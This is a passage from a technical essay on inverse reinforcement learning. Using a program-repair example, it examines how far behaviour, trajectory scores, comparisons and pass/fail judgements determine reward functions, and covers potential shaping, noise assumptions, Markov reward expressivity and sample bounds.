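We can turn them into a test by requiring the agent to strictly prefer what it does. Suppose there are two rooms, and the agent can stay in its current room or move to the other, but always moves. Leaving the first room for the second implies that the second has at least as high a value V, and leaving the second implies the reverse. The values must therefore be equal, which is possible only if both rooms have the same reward. The agent then has no reason to prefer moving, so its behaviour fails the test. These choices form a cycle like the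 ones that GARP forbids.

The test disappears once the reward can depend on the action too, since a reward of 1 for each move explains the agent's behaviour. From here on we allow this, and write r(s, a) for the reward for taking action a in state s. Each inequality then compares the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

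### An optimal agent repairs the program

The program repair example has six rewards of this kind, two in each of the states s1, sA and sB. One way to get the intended returns of 3, 1, 2 and 0 is to give 1 for writing the general fix, 2 for checking the work in either state, and 0 for everything else.

An optimal agent with these rewards writes the general fix and checks it (ac) every time. From this we learn only that no trajectory has a higher return than ac. Returns of 3, 1, 2 and 0 for ac, ad, bc and bd would fit this behaviour, as would 3, 2, 1 and 0, or 100, 0, 0 and 0. If we could give the agent a program with the patch already written, and saw it check that too, we would also learn that the return of bc is at least as high as that of bd.

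Returns of zero for all four trajectories also fit the behaviour, unless we make a further assumption about ties. Skalse and colleagues assume that an optimal agent takes every optimal action some of the time. Under this assumption, an agent that never submits immediately must consider doing so strictly worse. They admit that the assumption may be demanding, but argue that it does little harm if we only want a good policy. If it is wrong, the inferred reward function may exclude some optimal actions, but it will not recommend bad ones.

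### Moving reward between steps

Even if we knew all four returns, we would not know the six rewards. *Potential shaping* moves reward from one step to another without changing which behaviour is best. We choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, with Φ = 0 once the task is over. The new reward for a step from s to s′ is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the next state is random, we use the expected value of Φ(s′).

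To see that this preserves optimal policies, add up the extra terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that ends in sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last potential is zero because the task is over. In a task that never ends, γⁿ shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every trajectory from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀). With random transitions, the same holds for the expected return of every policy. Since this is true from any starting state, shaping does not change the ranking of policies.

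In the program repair example, let Φ(sA) = 2 and let the other potentials be zero. The reward for writing the general fix rises from 1 to 3. The reward for then checking it falls from 2 to 0, and the reward for submitting it unchecked falls from 0 to −2. The returns are still 3, 1, 2 and 0. Under the original rewards the agent likes checking its work, but under the new ones it gets nothing for checking a general fix and dislikes submitting one unchecked.

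*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that shaping preserves optimal policies, and that no other addition to the rewards is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. Any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a bad policy look optimal in some environment.

### All the rewards that fit an optimal policy

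When we know the environment, many more changes are harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them for an agent whose optimal actions we know in every state. With rewards of the form r(s, a), their result gives a recipe for every candidate:

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − d(s, a).

We can choose any value for v(s), the best expected return from each state, except that it must be zero once the task is over. The *shortfall* of an action, d(s, a), is how much the agent would lose by taking it and acting optimally afterwards. It must be zero for every optimal action, but we can choose any positive number for each of the others.

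Shaping changes v but not the shortfalls. An optimal policy therefore doesn't determine how the reward is spread over the steps or how bad each mistake would be. In the example, the agent might lose 2 points or 0.001 by submitting the general fix at once.

Neither gap matters for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues find that optimal behaviour narrows down the reward function less than almost any other source of information they study, including the behaviour of agents that make mistakes.

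### An agent whose mistakes follow a rule

Now suppose the agent favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. The standard model of this in machine learning is an *entropy-regularised* agent, which gets its reward at each step plus a bonus for spreading its choices. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). The agent's best policy is to choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, including later bonuses. As λ, called the *temperature*, falls towards zero, the agent becomes optimal.

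Economists derive the same probabilities from a different model, in which the agent always takes the best action but unseen influences change the rewards each time, as in the logit model. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if these influences follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the two models give identical choice probabilities for the same rewards, so no one can tell them apart from a record of states and actions. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' model because they see no clear reason why people would care about the entropy of their own policies.

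If the repair agent follows this model with a temperature of 1 and no discounting, checking is worth 2 more than submitting at once after either first action. The agent therefore checks with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.881. Because the value of continuing is the same after either first action, the first choice depends only on the reward of 1 for the general fix. The agent writes that fix with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.731, so it takes trajectory ac with probability 0.731 × 0.881, or about 0.644.

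We get the same number by choosing whole trajectories with probabilities proportional to exp(return). The four weights are e³, e¹, e² and e⁰, which add up to about 31.19.

| Trajectory | Intended return | Frequency | Log of its frequency divided by that of bd |
|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 3 | 0.644 | 3 |
| bc | 2 | 0.237 | 2 |
| ad | 1 | 0.087 | 1 |
| bd | 0 | 0.032 | 0 |

An observer who sees only the frequencies can compute the last column, which gives every difference in return. The observer then knows that checking the general fix is worth 2, which no one could infer from the optimal agent's behaviour.

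The shortcut through whole trajectories works in the example because each action leads to a known next state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that when transitions are random, the link between a trajectory's return and the probabilities of its actions also includes a term for how much better or worse each next state was than expected. In that case, an analyst should work from the choices in each state.

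### What the noisy policy leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any policy that takes every action with positive probability, and any choice of values v(s), exactly one reward function fits:

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + λ log π(a | s).

This differs from the recipe for the optimal agent only in the shortfall d(s, a), which we could previously choose. It is now −λ log π(a | s), which we can observe. Even the best action has a small shortfall here, because v includes the bonus for spreading choices. We can still choose the values v(s) freely, and changing them amounts to potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion and extend it to a slightly different model of noisy choice.

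Cao and colleagues check this by counting. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom. The example has six rewards and three independent probabilities, and the three remaining degrees of freedom are the potentials of s1, sA and sB. By contrast, when each state has a single best action, the optimal agent's policy provides only inequalities between the rewards, not equations.

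Setting every v(s) to zero gives an especially simple candidate, in which the reward for an action is λ times the logarithm of its probability. In the example, the returns for ac, ad, bc and bd are then about −0.44, −2.44, −1.44 and −3.44, each 3.44 below the intended return. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this candidate to compare policies without deciding which reward function is the true one. Shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so any candidate gives the right difference between two policies in the same environment.

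### The sizes come from the assumed noise

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward function than one that doesn't. The extra information comes from our assumption that the agent makes mistakes less often when they lose it more reward, and that we know exactly how much less often.

Suppose the agent chooses each trajectory with a probability proportional to its return, instead of the exponential of its return. To give the same frequencies, the returns of ac, bc, ad and bd must then be in the ratio 20.1 to 7.4 to 2.7 to 1. The ranking is the same, but the difference in return between ac and bc is now more than seven times the difference between ad and bd, whereas the two differences are equal under the exponential rule. As with the choices between tea and coffee in the introduction, we couldn't determine from any record of the agent's choices which rule to use.

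The temperature is also an assumption. An agent with returns of 30, 10, 20 and 0 and a temperature of 10 would produce the same frequencies as ours. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1, so they measure rewards in units of the agent's noise. We therefore can't tell whether an erratic agent cares little about the task or chooses carelessly.

Less obvious assumptions matter too. The other model that Skalse and colleagues consider, the *Boltzmann-rational* agent, chooses noisily but values each action as if all its later choices would be optimal. For example, a commuter can take a direct road or drive to a fork, where two more roads lead to work. If all three routes are equally good and the temperature is 1, an entropy-regularised commuter takes each route a third of the time, and so drives to the fork on two-thirds of days. A Boltzmann-rational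 commuter drives to the fork on half of days. An analyst who observes two-thirds will conclude that the routes are equally good if they assume the first model, but that the fork is better by log 2, or about 0.69, if they assume the second.

Even under the right model, our estimates of the sizes depend on rare events. In 100 repairs, we would expect to see about 64 of ac and three of bd. If we saw bd only twice, the estimated difference between ac and bd would rise from about 3.1 to 3.5. At half the temperature, bd would occur about once in 466 repairs, and at a tenth of it, about once in ten trillion. As the agent gets closer to optimal, we could still learn the sizes in principle, but we would have to observe more and more repairs to do so.

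### What economists fix in advance

Economists knew about this ambiguity well before Cao and colleagues described it for entropy-regularised agents. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that choice probabilities alone do not determine rewards in dynamic discrete choice. As Kang restates the result, two reward functions lead to the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by potential shaping.

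Economists usually want a single reward function, so they fix some of the rewards in advance. They choose an *anchor action* in each state and assume that they know its reward, which is often set to zero. *Sensitivity Analysis for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2024) describes this as standard in many applications. The anchors supply the one missing equation for each state, and Magnac and Thesmar showed that all the other rewards are then determined.

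For the repair agent, we can set the reward for the patch and the reward for submitting at once to zero, and work backwards:

1. After the general fix, the agent submits at once with probability 0.119. That action has a reward of zero and nothing follows it, so the value of state sA is −log 0.119, or 2.13. The same holds for sB.
2. The agent checks with probability 0.881, so the reward for checking is 2.13 + log 0.881, which is 2.
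3. Writing the patch has no reward of its own but leads to sB, which is worth 2.13. The agent writes it with probability 0.269, so the value of s1 is 2.13 − log 0.269, or 3.44.
4. The agent writes the general fix with probability 0.731, which leads to sA, so its reward is 3.44 + log 0.731 − 2.13, or 1.

These are the rewards we started with. But if we anchor checking instead of submitting in state sA, the same frequencies give the shaped version, in which the general fix has a reward of 3 and submitting it unchecked has a reward of −2.

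Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and says that it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust consider it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that an anchor never prevents the model from fitting the agent's behaviour. But setting an action's reward to zero in every state also assumes that its reward is the same in every state, which we cannot confirm from the behaviour. In our example, this means assuming that submitting a general fix is in itself no better than submitting a patch. If that is wrong, the model's predictions can fail when actions start leading to different states.

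The assumption is easier to defend when the analyst has other information about the anchor. In Rust's study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, whose payoff reflects the cost of a new engine. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that an outside option, such as buying nothing, may reasonably have an immediate reward of zero.

Economists often assume a value for the discount factor as well. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025), Magnac and Thesmar also showed that, without restrictions on preferences, choice probabilities cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs. For example, if the reward for each action is the earlier candidate, λ log π(a | s), the value of every state is zero. Discounting future values then has no effect, so this reward function fits equally well whether the agent is patient or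 cares only about the present.

Some restrictions on rewards do help identify the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, consider cases where the analyst knows that certain immediate rewards are equal but the prospects that follow differ. A difference in behaviour must then come from the agent's concern for the future. They find an earlier condition of Magnac and Thesmar's less useful in practice, because it restricts a mixture of present and future rewards about which economists rarely have intuitions.

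### Assuming that reward comes only at the end

We can also remove the shaping ambiguity by assuming that the agent gets no reward until its last step. In the program repair example, both first actions then have a reward of zero. We can infer from the frequencies that the reward is 3 for checking the general fix, 1 for submitting it, 2 for checking the patch and 0 for submitting it, up to a constant added to all four.

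The potentials Φ(s1), Φ(sA) and Φ(sB) must now all be equal, because shaping would add Φ(sA) − Φ(s1) to the reward for the general fix and Φ(sB) − Φ(s1) to the reward for the patch, and both differences must be zero. Equal potentials only shift the four final rewards by the same amount.

But the agent's behaviour did not help exclude the other candidate reward functions. An agent that gets 1 for writing the general fix and 2 for checking chooses each trajectory as often as one that gets all its reward at the end. Some end-only reward function would have fitted any positive frequencies of the four trajectories, so those frequencies could not have contradicted the assumption that reward comes only at the end.

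Behaviour can contradict the assumption that reward comes only at the end when different paths lead to the same state. Suppose the general fix and the patch turned out to be the same program, and so led to the same state. An agent rewarded only for its last step would have no reason to prefer either, and would write each half the time. If the agent we observed wrote the general fix 73 per cent of the time, no end-only reward function would fit. An even split would fit an end-only function, but it would fit the shaped versions of that function equally well, because they lead to the same behaviour.

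Knowing the final reward is also not enough to identify the earlier ones. Cao and colleagues consider tasks of fixed length in which the analyst knows the final reward. If the earlier rewards may vary from step to step, the agent's behaviour is consistent with any values for the earlier states. To remove the ambiguity, the analyst has to know that the earlier rewards are zero. In chess, the analyst knows this from the rules if the agent cares only about the result. But a player who also enjoys reaching certain positions could make the same moves with the same frequencies, provided that leaving each position brought disappointment equal to the enjoyment of reaching it.

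## What does one score per trajectory reveal about the rewards within it?

We now set aside the agent's behaviour and suppose we have only an evaluator's scores of whole trajectories. In the best case, each score is the exact return, so each trajectory gives us one equation in which its rewards add up to its score.

### Returns as linear equations

The program repair example has six unknown rewards and four trajectories. Each row below counts how often a trajectory contains each step:

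| Trajectory | General fix in s1 | Patch in s1 | Check in sA | Submit in sA | Check in sB | Submit in sB | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| ad | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bc | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| bd | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The counts in a row, each multiplied by the reward for its step, must add up to the return. In a longer task an agent might repeat a step, so a count could exceed 1. With discounting, a step at time t would add γᵗ to the count instead of 1.

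We already know one solution: 1 for the general fix, 2 for checking in either state, and 0 for everything else. To find the others, we look for changes to the rewards that leave every total as it is. Mathematicians call the set of such changes the *null space* of the table. If we raise the reward for the general fix by x, the returns of ac and ad both rise by x, so we have to lower both rewards in sA by x. The same goes for the patch and the rewards in sB, with some other amount y. Nothing else is free, because once we have chosen the rewards for the two first actions, each equation determines one of the other four. The candidate set is therefore

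r(s1, a) = 1 + x, r(sA, c) = 2 − x, r(sA, d) = −x,

r(s1, b) = y, r(sB, c) = 2 − y, r(sB, d) = −y,

for any x and y. This is exactly potential shaping, with Φ(sA) = x and Φ(sB) = y. The potential of s1 must be zero, because shaping lowers every return by Φ(s1) and we know the returns. The noisy agent's behaviour left all three potentials open, so exact returns tell us one number more.

Skalse and colleagues prove the general result for discounted tasks that never end. The returns of all trajectories from the starting states determine the reward function up to two kinds of change: potential shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state, and any change to the reward on steps the agent can never reach.

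To see why, suppose two reward functions give every complete trajectory the same return. If the second function gives 5 more than the first along one route to a state s, it must give 5 less along every continuation from s. Any other route to s can lead into the same continuations, so (apart from discounting) the second function must give 5 more along that route too. This difference depends only on s, which makes it a potential. The same argument works for our undiscounted example.

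Random transitions can remove some of this freedom. Suppose the agent had only one first action, which led to sA or sB at random, and the reward for that action could not depend on which state followed. If we raised that reward by x, we would have to lower all four later rewards by x, so sA and sB would need equal potentials. Missing scores add freedom. If nobody scored bd, any reward for submitting the patch at once would fit.

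### When scores can contradict a sum of rewards

Whatever the four scores are, some set of six rewards fits them, because we can choose x and y and solve for the rest. So we can't use the scores to test whether the evaluator's return is a sum of step rewards.

Suppose instead that the rewards for checking and submitting do not depend on what the agent wrote first. There are now only four unknown rewards, one for each action, and the scores must satisfy

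ac + bd = ad + bc,

because each side contains every reward once. The returns 3, 1, 2 and 0 pass this test, since 3 + 0 = 1 + 2. If the last return were 1 instead of 0, the left side would be 4 and the right side 3. Checking would then add 2 after the general fix but only 1 after the patch, which no single reward for checking can match.

The number of independent equations, those we can't derive from the others, determines how many tests the scores provide. With six rewards, all four equations are independent, which leaves 6 − 4 = 2 free directions and 4 − 4 = 0 tests. With four rewards, only three equations are independent, which leaves 4 − 3 = 1 free direction and 4 − 3 = 1 test. The free direction moves reward from both first actions to both second actions.

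The gap grows quickly with task length. A task with ten steps and two options at each has 1,024 trajectories. If the reward for an option depends only on the step at which the agent takes it, there are 20 unknown rewards and 11 independent equations, so exact returns provide 1,013 tests. If the reward may also depend on all the agent's earlier choices, there are 2,046 unknown rewards and no tests.

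We can get a test only by treating the general fix and the patch as leading to the same state. As with Maurice's two ways of staying at home, we can't tell from the scores whether that is right.

### Comparisons, lotteries and rankings

Few evaluators can report an exact return, and many find it easier to say which of two trajectories is better. If their choices follow the logit model and we know how noisy they are, the log odds of each choice give the difference between the two returns. Skalse and colleagues show that the only information we lose is a constant added to every return, so all three potentials in the example are possible again. If the evaluator compares only trajectories that begin in the same state, each starting state has its own unknown constant.

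We would learn far more from comparisons of fragments than from one score per trajectory. If the evaluator can compare a single step with doing nothing, the log odds of its choice give the reward for that step. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of all fragments determine the reward for every possible step.

This result depends on comparing fragments of different lengths. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that comparisons of equally long fragments cannot be used to detect a constant added to the reward for every step, because it changes both totals equally. In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, this constant can change what the agent should do. If the reward for each step is −1, the agent should reach the goal as quickly as possible, but adding 2 to every reward makes each step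 worth +1, and the agent should then never reach the goal.

An evaluator could also choose between lotteries over trajectories. Enough of these choices determine the returns up to their scale and an added constant, as with the utilities of tea and coffee. The noisy comparisons also fixed the scale, but only because we assumed we knew the amount of noise.

If the evaluator ranks whole trajectories and never makes a mistake, we learn only their order, which in the example is ac, bc, ad, bd. Skalse and colleagues prove that such rankings can never rule out shaping or changes of scale, and note that some environments allow further changes to the reward. They do not fully characterise what the rankings leave undetermined.

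How much a ranking can show about the sizes of rewards depends on the task and on our assumptions. If each action in the example has a single reward, then ranking bc above ad means that checking instead of submitting is worth more than writing the general fix instead of the patch. Rankings of fragments can also determine the exact ratio between two rewards. In one environment that Skalse and colleagues construct, one action earns 1 and another earns 1 + γ. Taking the second action once is exactly as good as taking the first twice, so the ratio of their rewards must be 1 + γ. In another of their environments, only the first step earns anything, and any positive reward for that step fits the ranking.

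A correct ranking of outcomes may not be enough to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The risky action is better on average. If the prize were 9, the safe action would be better, but the ranking of the three outcomes would be the same.

### Pass or fail

None of these theorems covers an evaluator who reports only a pass or a fail. In our example, a pass means a return of at least 2, so the four equations become inequalities:

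r(s1, a) + r(sA, c) ≥ 2, r(s1, a) + r(sA, d) < 2,

r(s1, b) + r(sB, c) ≥ 2, r(s1, b) + r(sB, d) < 2.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first shows that checking the general fix is better than submitting it at once. The third and fourth give the same result for the patch. But the inequalities for the two first actions are identical, so we can swap all the rewards that involve the general fix with those that involve the patch. The returns of ac, ad, bc and bd are then 2, 0, 3 and 1. These also fit the scores, although the patch is now the better choice.

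The table shows what we can learn about the returns in the example from each kind of score. In every row, we can still move reward between the steps by potential shaping.

| What the evaluator reports | Returns of ac, ad, bc and bd that fit |
|---|---|
| Exact returns | 3, 1, 2, 0 |
| Noisy comparisons, with known noise | 3 + k, 1 + k, 2 + k, k, for any k |
| Choices between lotteries | 3m + k, m + k, 2m + k, k, for any k and any positive m |
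| Ranking without mistakes | any with ac > bc > ad > bd |
| Pass or fail | any with ac and bc at least 2, and ad and bd below 2 |

If we treated a pass as a return of 1 and a fail as a return of 0, we would wrongly conclude that the general fix is worth no more than the patch. A reward of 1 for checking and 0 for everything else would fit these returns perfectly. The scores would also pass the additivity test, since 1 + 0 = 0 + 1.

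Pass-or-fail scores also make the additivity test much weaker. Suppose again that each action has a single reward. If the evaluator passed ac and bd but failed ad and bc, the first two returns would add up to at least 4 and the other two to less than 4. The two sums have to be equal, so this pattern is impossible, and so is its opposite. Each of the other 14 of the 16 possible patterns fits some set of rewards.

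We could learn more from an evaluator who makes mistakes. Suppose the log odds of a pass equal the return minus 2. The evaluator would pass ac 73 per cent of the time, bc 50 per cent, ad 27 per cent and bd 12 per cent. Many repeated evaluations would let us work out all four returns, including the advantage of the general fix. As with the noisy agent, the sizes of the returns would come from our assumption about the mistakes.

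### Is the intended objective a sum of rewards at all?

So far we have assumed that the evaluator's objective is a sum of rewards for steps. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of some reward signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this hypothesis for *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step.

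They find tasks that no Markov reward function can express. We can adapt their main example to program repair. Suppose the evaluator thinks one safeguard is enough, and so wants either a general fix submitted at once or a patch that the agent has checked. The evaluator considers checking a general fix a waste of time and submitting an unchecked patch careless. If the general fix and the patch lead to the same state, these preferences form one of the two patterns we just ruled out. Another example is a robot that should always move in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. In such tasks, the evaluator wants to separate policies whose values are linked under any Markov reward function.

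Abel and colleagues use linear programs to find a reward function that expresses a given task or show that none exists. When the task is a ranking of trajectories, the program searches for rewards whose totals put the trajectories in the right order, much as Afriat's inequalities are used to find utilities that fit a list of purchases. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under almost all the conditions they tried, no reward function could express some of the sets, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. These results don't show how often real objectives can't be expressed, because people don't choose their objectives at random.

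The evaluator who wants one safeguard can easily fix this by keeping sA and sB separate. If the state records everything the agent has done, the reward for a step can be how much that step raises the value of the history so far. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) notes that this works for any preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But the agent may be unable to remember its whole history, and recording all of it again creates so many unknown rewards that no trajectory scores could contradict them.

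Bowling and colleagues also work out what Markov rewards require. Their evaluator has preferences over lotteries of histories of every length. The preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which concerns what happens when we put the same step t before two histories A and B. In terms of utility, it requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

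where the discount γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step t. They prove that the five axioms hold exactly when some Markov reward function r satisfies

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

and expected utility represents the preferences. If γ(t) is always 1, utility is a plain sum of rewards.

This version of the hypothesis can fit returns that fail our additivity test, such as 3, 1, 2 and 1. They fit if whatever follows the patch counts half and the rewards are 1 for either first action, 2 for checking and 0 for submitting. The return of bc is then 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, and the other three also match. The evaluator who wants one safeguard still doesn't fit, because checking lowers the return after a general fix and raises it after a patch, and a discount cannot be negative. A failed additivity test may therefore mean only that the discount varies.

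Some objectives break the other axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward signal cannot represent goals that include incomparable options, such as the egg and the wedding album in Thornley's example. Limits on how often something may go wrong can break the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which is better. Suppose a developer wants the fastest repair method that fails at most 10 per cent of the time:

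- Method A takes two hours and never fails.
- Method B takes one hour and fails 20 per cent of the time.
- Method C takes three hours and never fails.

The developer prefers A to B. But if a coin toss will replace the chosen method with C half the time, B is the better choice, because the mix of B and C fails only 10 per cent of the time and is faster on average than the mix of A and C. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. A failure rate is a property of the policy, so no score for a single repair could express this objective, however much information the state contained.

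Risk aversion can be easier to handle. In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the evaluator cares mainly about avoiding variation in the total, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received. A Markov reward function can express this if the state records the first result, but not otherwise. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which Markov rewards can express several objectives at once, attitudes to risk, and *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

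### What do people judge when they score unfinished work?

The argument that comparisons of fragments reveal the reward for every step depends on people judging a fragment by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. But people may also consider what is likely to happen next. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and another that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, but most people would probably prefer the second.

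They propose that people judge fragments by *regret*, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. Without chance events, the regret of a fragment is

V(start) − partial return − V(end),

where V is the best return available from a state onwards. To compare the two accounts, they taught people the rules of a delivery game, with the rewards expressed in dollars, and then asked them which of two short drives they preferred. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

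Regret predicted the answers better than partial return did. Its average prediction error, measured by log loss, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The improvement over partial return is modest, like giving each actual answer a probability of about 57 per cent instead of 54. But when Knox and colleagues looked only at pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants still tended to prefer drives that left the van better placed, so people seem to take the future into account to some extent, at least in this game.

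The two accounts often agree about complete trajectories. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that they give identical predictions when both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. When chance is involved, they can differ. For example, someone who buys a winning lottery ticket gets a high return, even though buying the ticket was a poor decision.

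For unfinished work, the scoring method determines whether scores can distinguish between shaped versions of a reward function. Suppose the agent has written the general fix and nothing more. The partial return is 1 under the original rewards and 3 under the shaped version from the last section, so if an evaluator scored only the work so far, we could tell which version is right. If the evaluator also adds the value of the best continuation, the score is 3 under both versions (1 + 2 under the original rewards and 3 + 0 under the shaped ones). Regret is zero under both, because writing the general fix was the best decision.

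*SP3O* (2026) reports that most existing work on learning from comparisons assumes partial return anyway, and proposes a model that lies between partial return and regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the case where people actually judge by regret. An analyst who assumes partial return then mistakes the negative of each action's shortfall for its reward. In our example, the inferred rewards would be 0 for the general fix, −1 for the patch, 0 for checking and −2 for submitting at once. These are the original rewards after potential shaping with Φ = V, so they lead to the same best policy in the same environment.

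The mistake is more serious when people are wrong about what will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right side of a grid. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so she approves when it moves left. An analyst who assumes she understands the grid and judges by regret will infer that she wants the robot to go left.

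Marklund and Van Roy instead score a fragment by its partial return plus the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The analyst infers the rewards and the estimates together. They prove that this recovers rewards that reflect the person's goals under two conditions. Her preferences over complete futures must follow some reward function, and her judgements of fragments must be consistent with a single set of expectations about the future. Under those expectations, how a trajectory begins must not affect how the agent spends its time in the long run.

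In a test on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who had the same goal but different beliefs about the walls, the method recovered nearly the same rewards from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons from each person to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range of the rewards. The method also works if people judge by partial return, since the inferred estimates of the future can all be zero. It learns faster if both fragments in each comparison end in the same state, because the person's estimate of the future is then the same for both and cancels out.

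## How many outcome rewards are needed to learn good behaviour?

Outcome rewards don't determine the rewards for single steps, but a learner doesn't need step rewards to act well. It needs to compare policies by their *value*, J(π), the expected return of policy π. If two reward functions match on the return of each trajectory, they also match on the value of each policy, so a learner can use either one to find the best policy.

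Learning from outcome scores is difficult because the scores are often noisy and long tasks have far more trajectories than anyone can score. We can therefore ask how many scored trajectories a learner needs to find a policy that scores well, whether or not the scores capture what the evaluator wants.

### Fitting step rewards to total scores

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, analyse a simple method. Someone has collected n trajectories with a fixed policy and recorded the total reward R of each. The learner starts with a class of possible reward functions and picks the r that minimises

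Σ [r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R]²,

where the outer sum runs over the recorded trajectories and H, the *horizon*, is the number of steps. It then fills in the missing step rewards with the fitted ones and runs any standard algorithm that expects a reward for every step.

Call the fitted reward function r̂, and write Ĵ(π) for the value of π under r̂. If every total lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every policy satisfies

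|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ c H^(3/2) √(C(π) log(N/δ) / n),

where c is a constant and N is the number of reward functions in the class. C(π) measures coverage. For each step, state and action, we divide the probability that π gets there by the probability that the data-collecting policy does, and C(π) is the largest of these ratios. If the data-collecting policy writes the general fix in one repair out of a hundred, C(π) is at least 100 for a policy that always writes it. Under this bound, halving the error takes four times as many trajectories, and keeping it the same when the task is twice as long takes eight times as many.

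The bound assumes that the return is a sum of step rewards, that the class of reward functions contains the true one, and that the data cover the policies of interest. The second assumption fails if the evaluator wants exactly one safeguard, as in the last section, but every reward function in the class treats the general fix and the patch as the same state. More data then only lead the learner to the closest wrong reward function in the class.

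A learner could avoid this by letting each reward depend on everything the agent has done so far, but it would then need far more data. For example, a task might have 20 steps with two actions at each, where every step reward is either 0 or 1/20. If the reward depends only on the step and the action, there are 40 unknown rewards, and log N is about 28. If it depends on the whole history, there are about 2.1 million unknown rewards, and log N is about 1.5 million.

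Including the whole history in the state also worsens coverage. A policy that acts at random takes each action at each step half the time, so without the history C(π) is at most 2 for every policy. But the random policy follows any particular sequence of 20 actions only about once in a million attempts, so with the history C(π) is about a million for a policy that always follows one sequence.

This is usually the case with language models, where the state is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering the steps then amounts to covering whole trajectories. Their result helps more in tasks such as robotics, where different paths can lead to the same state.

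### Why errors that cancel do little harm

The fitted rewards for single steps can be badly wrong even when their errors cancel in the totals. A new policy might combine the steps differently, and the errors would then no longer cancel. Jia and colleagues prove that this does little harm when the data cover the steps well.

If the fitted rewards gave every trajectory the right total, their errors would be potential shaping, as in the last section. The errors would add up to the same amount along every route to a state, and they would cancel for a new policy too.

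With a finite number of noisy scores, the errors along different routes to a state may differ, but they can differ by a lot only at states that the data-collecting policy rarely visits. A new policy visits those states at most C(π) times as often. The bound therefore depends on the worst ratio for a single step rather than the product of the ratios for all steps.

The learner also has to avoid policies that look good only because of such errors. One way is to collect data that cover every policy it might choose. Another is *pessimism*, in which the learner judges each policy by an unfavourable reward function that still fits the scores reasonably well, and chooses the policy that does best by this standard. The data then need to cover only an optimal policy.

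Similar bounds hold if the evaluator only compares pairs of trajectories and follows the Bradley–Terry model, but Jia and colleagues' bound then grows exponentially with the range of possible returns. When one trajectory is far better than another, the evaluator almost always picks it, so the choices provide little information about how much better it is.

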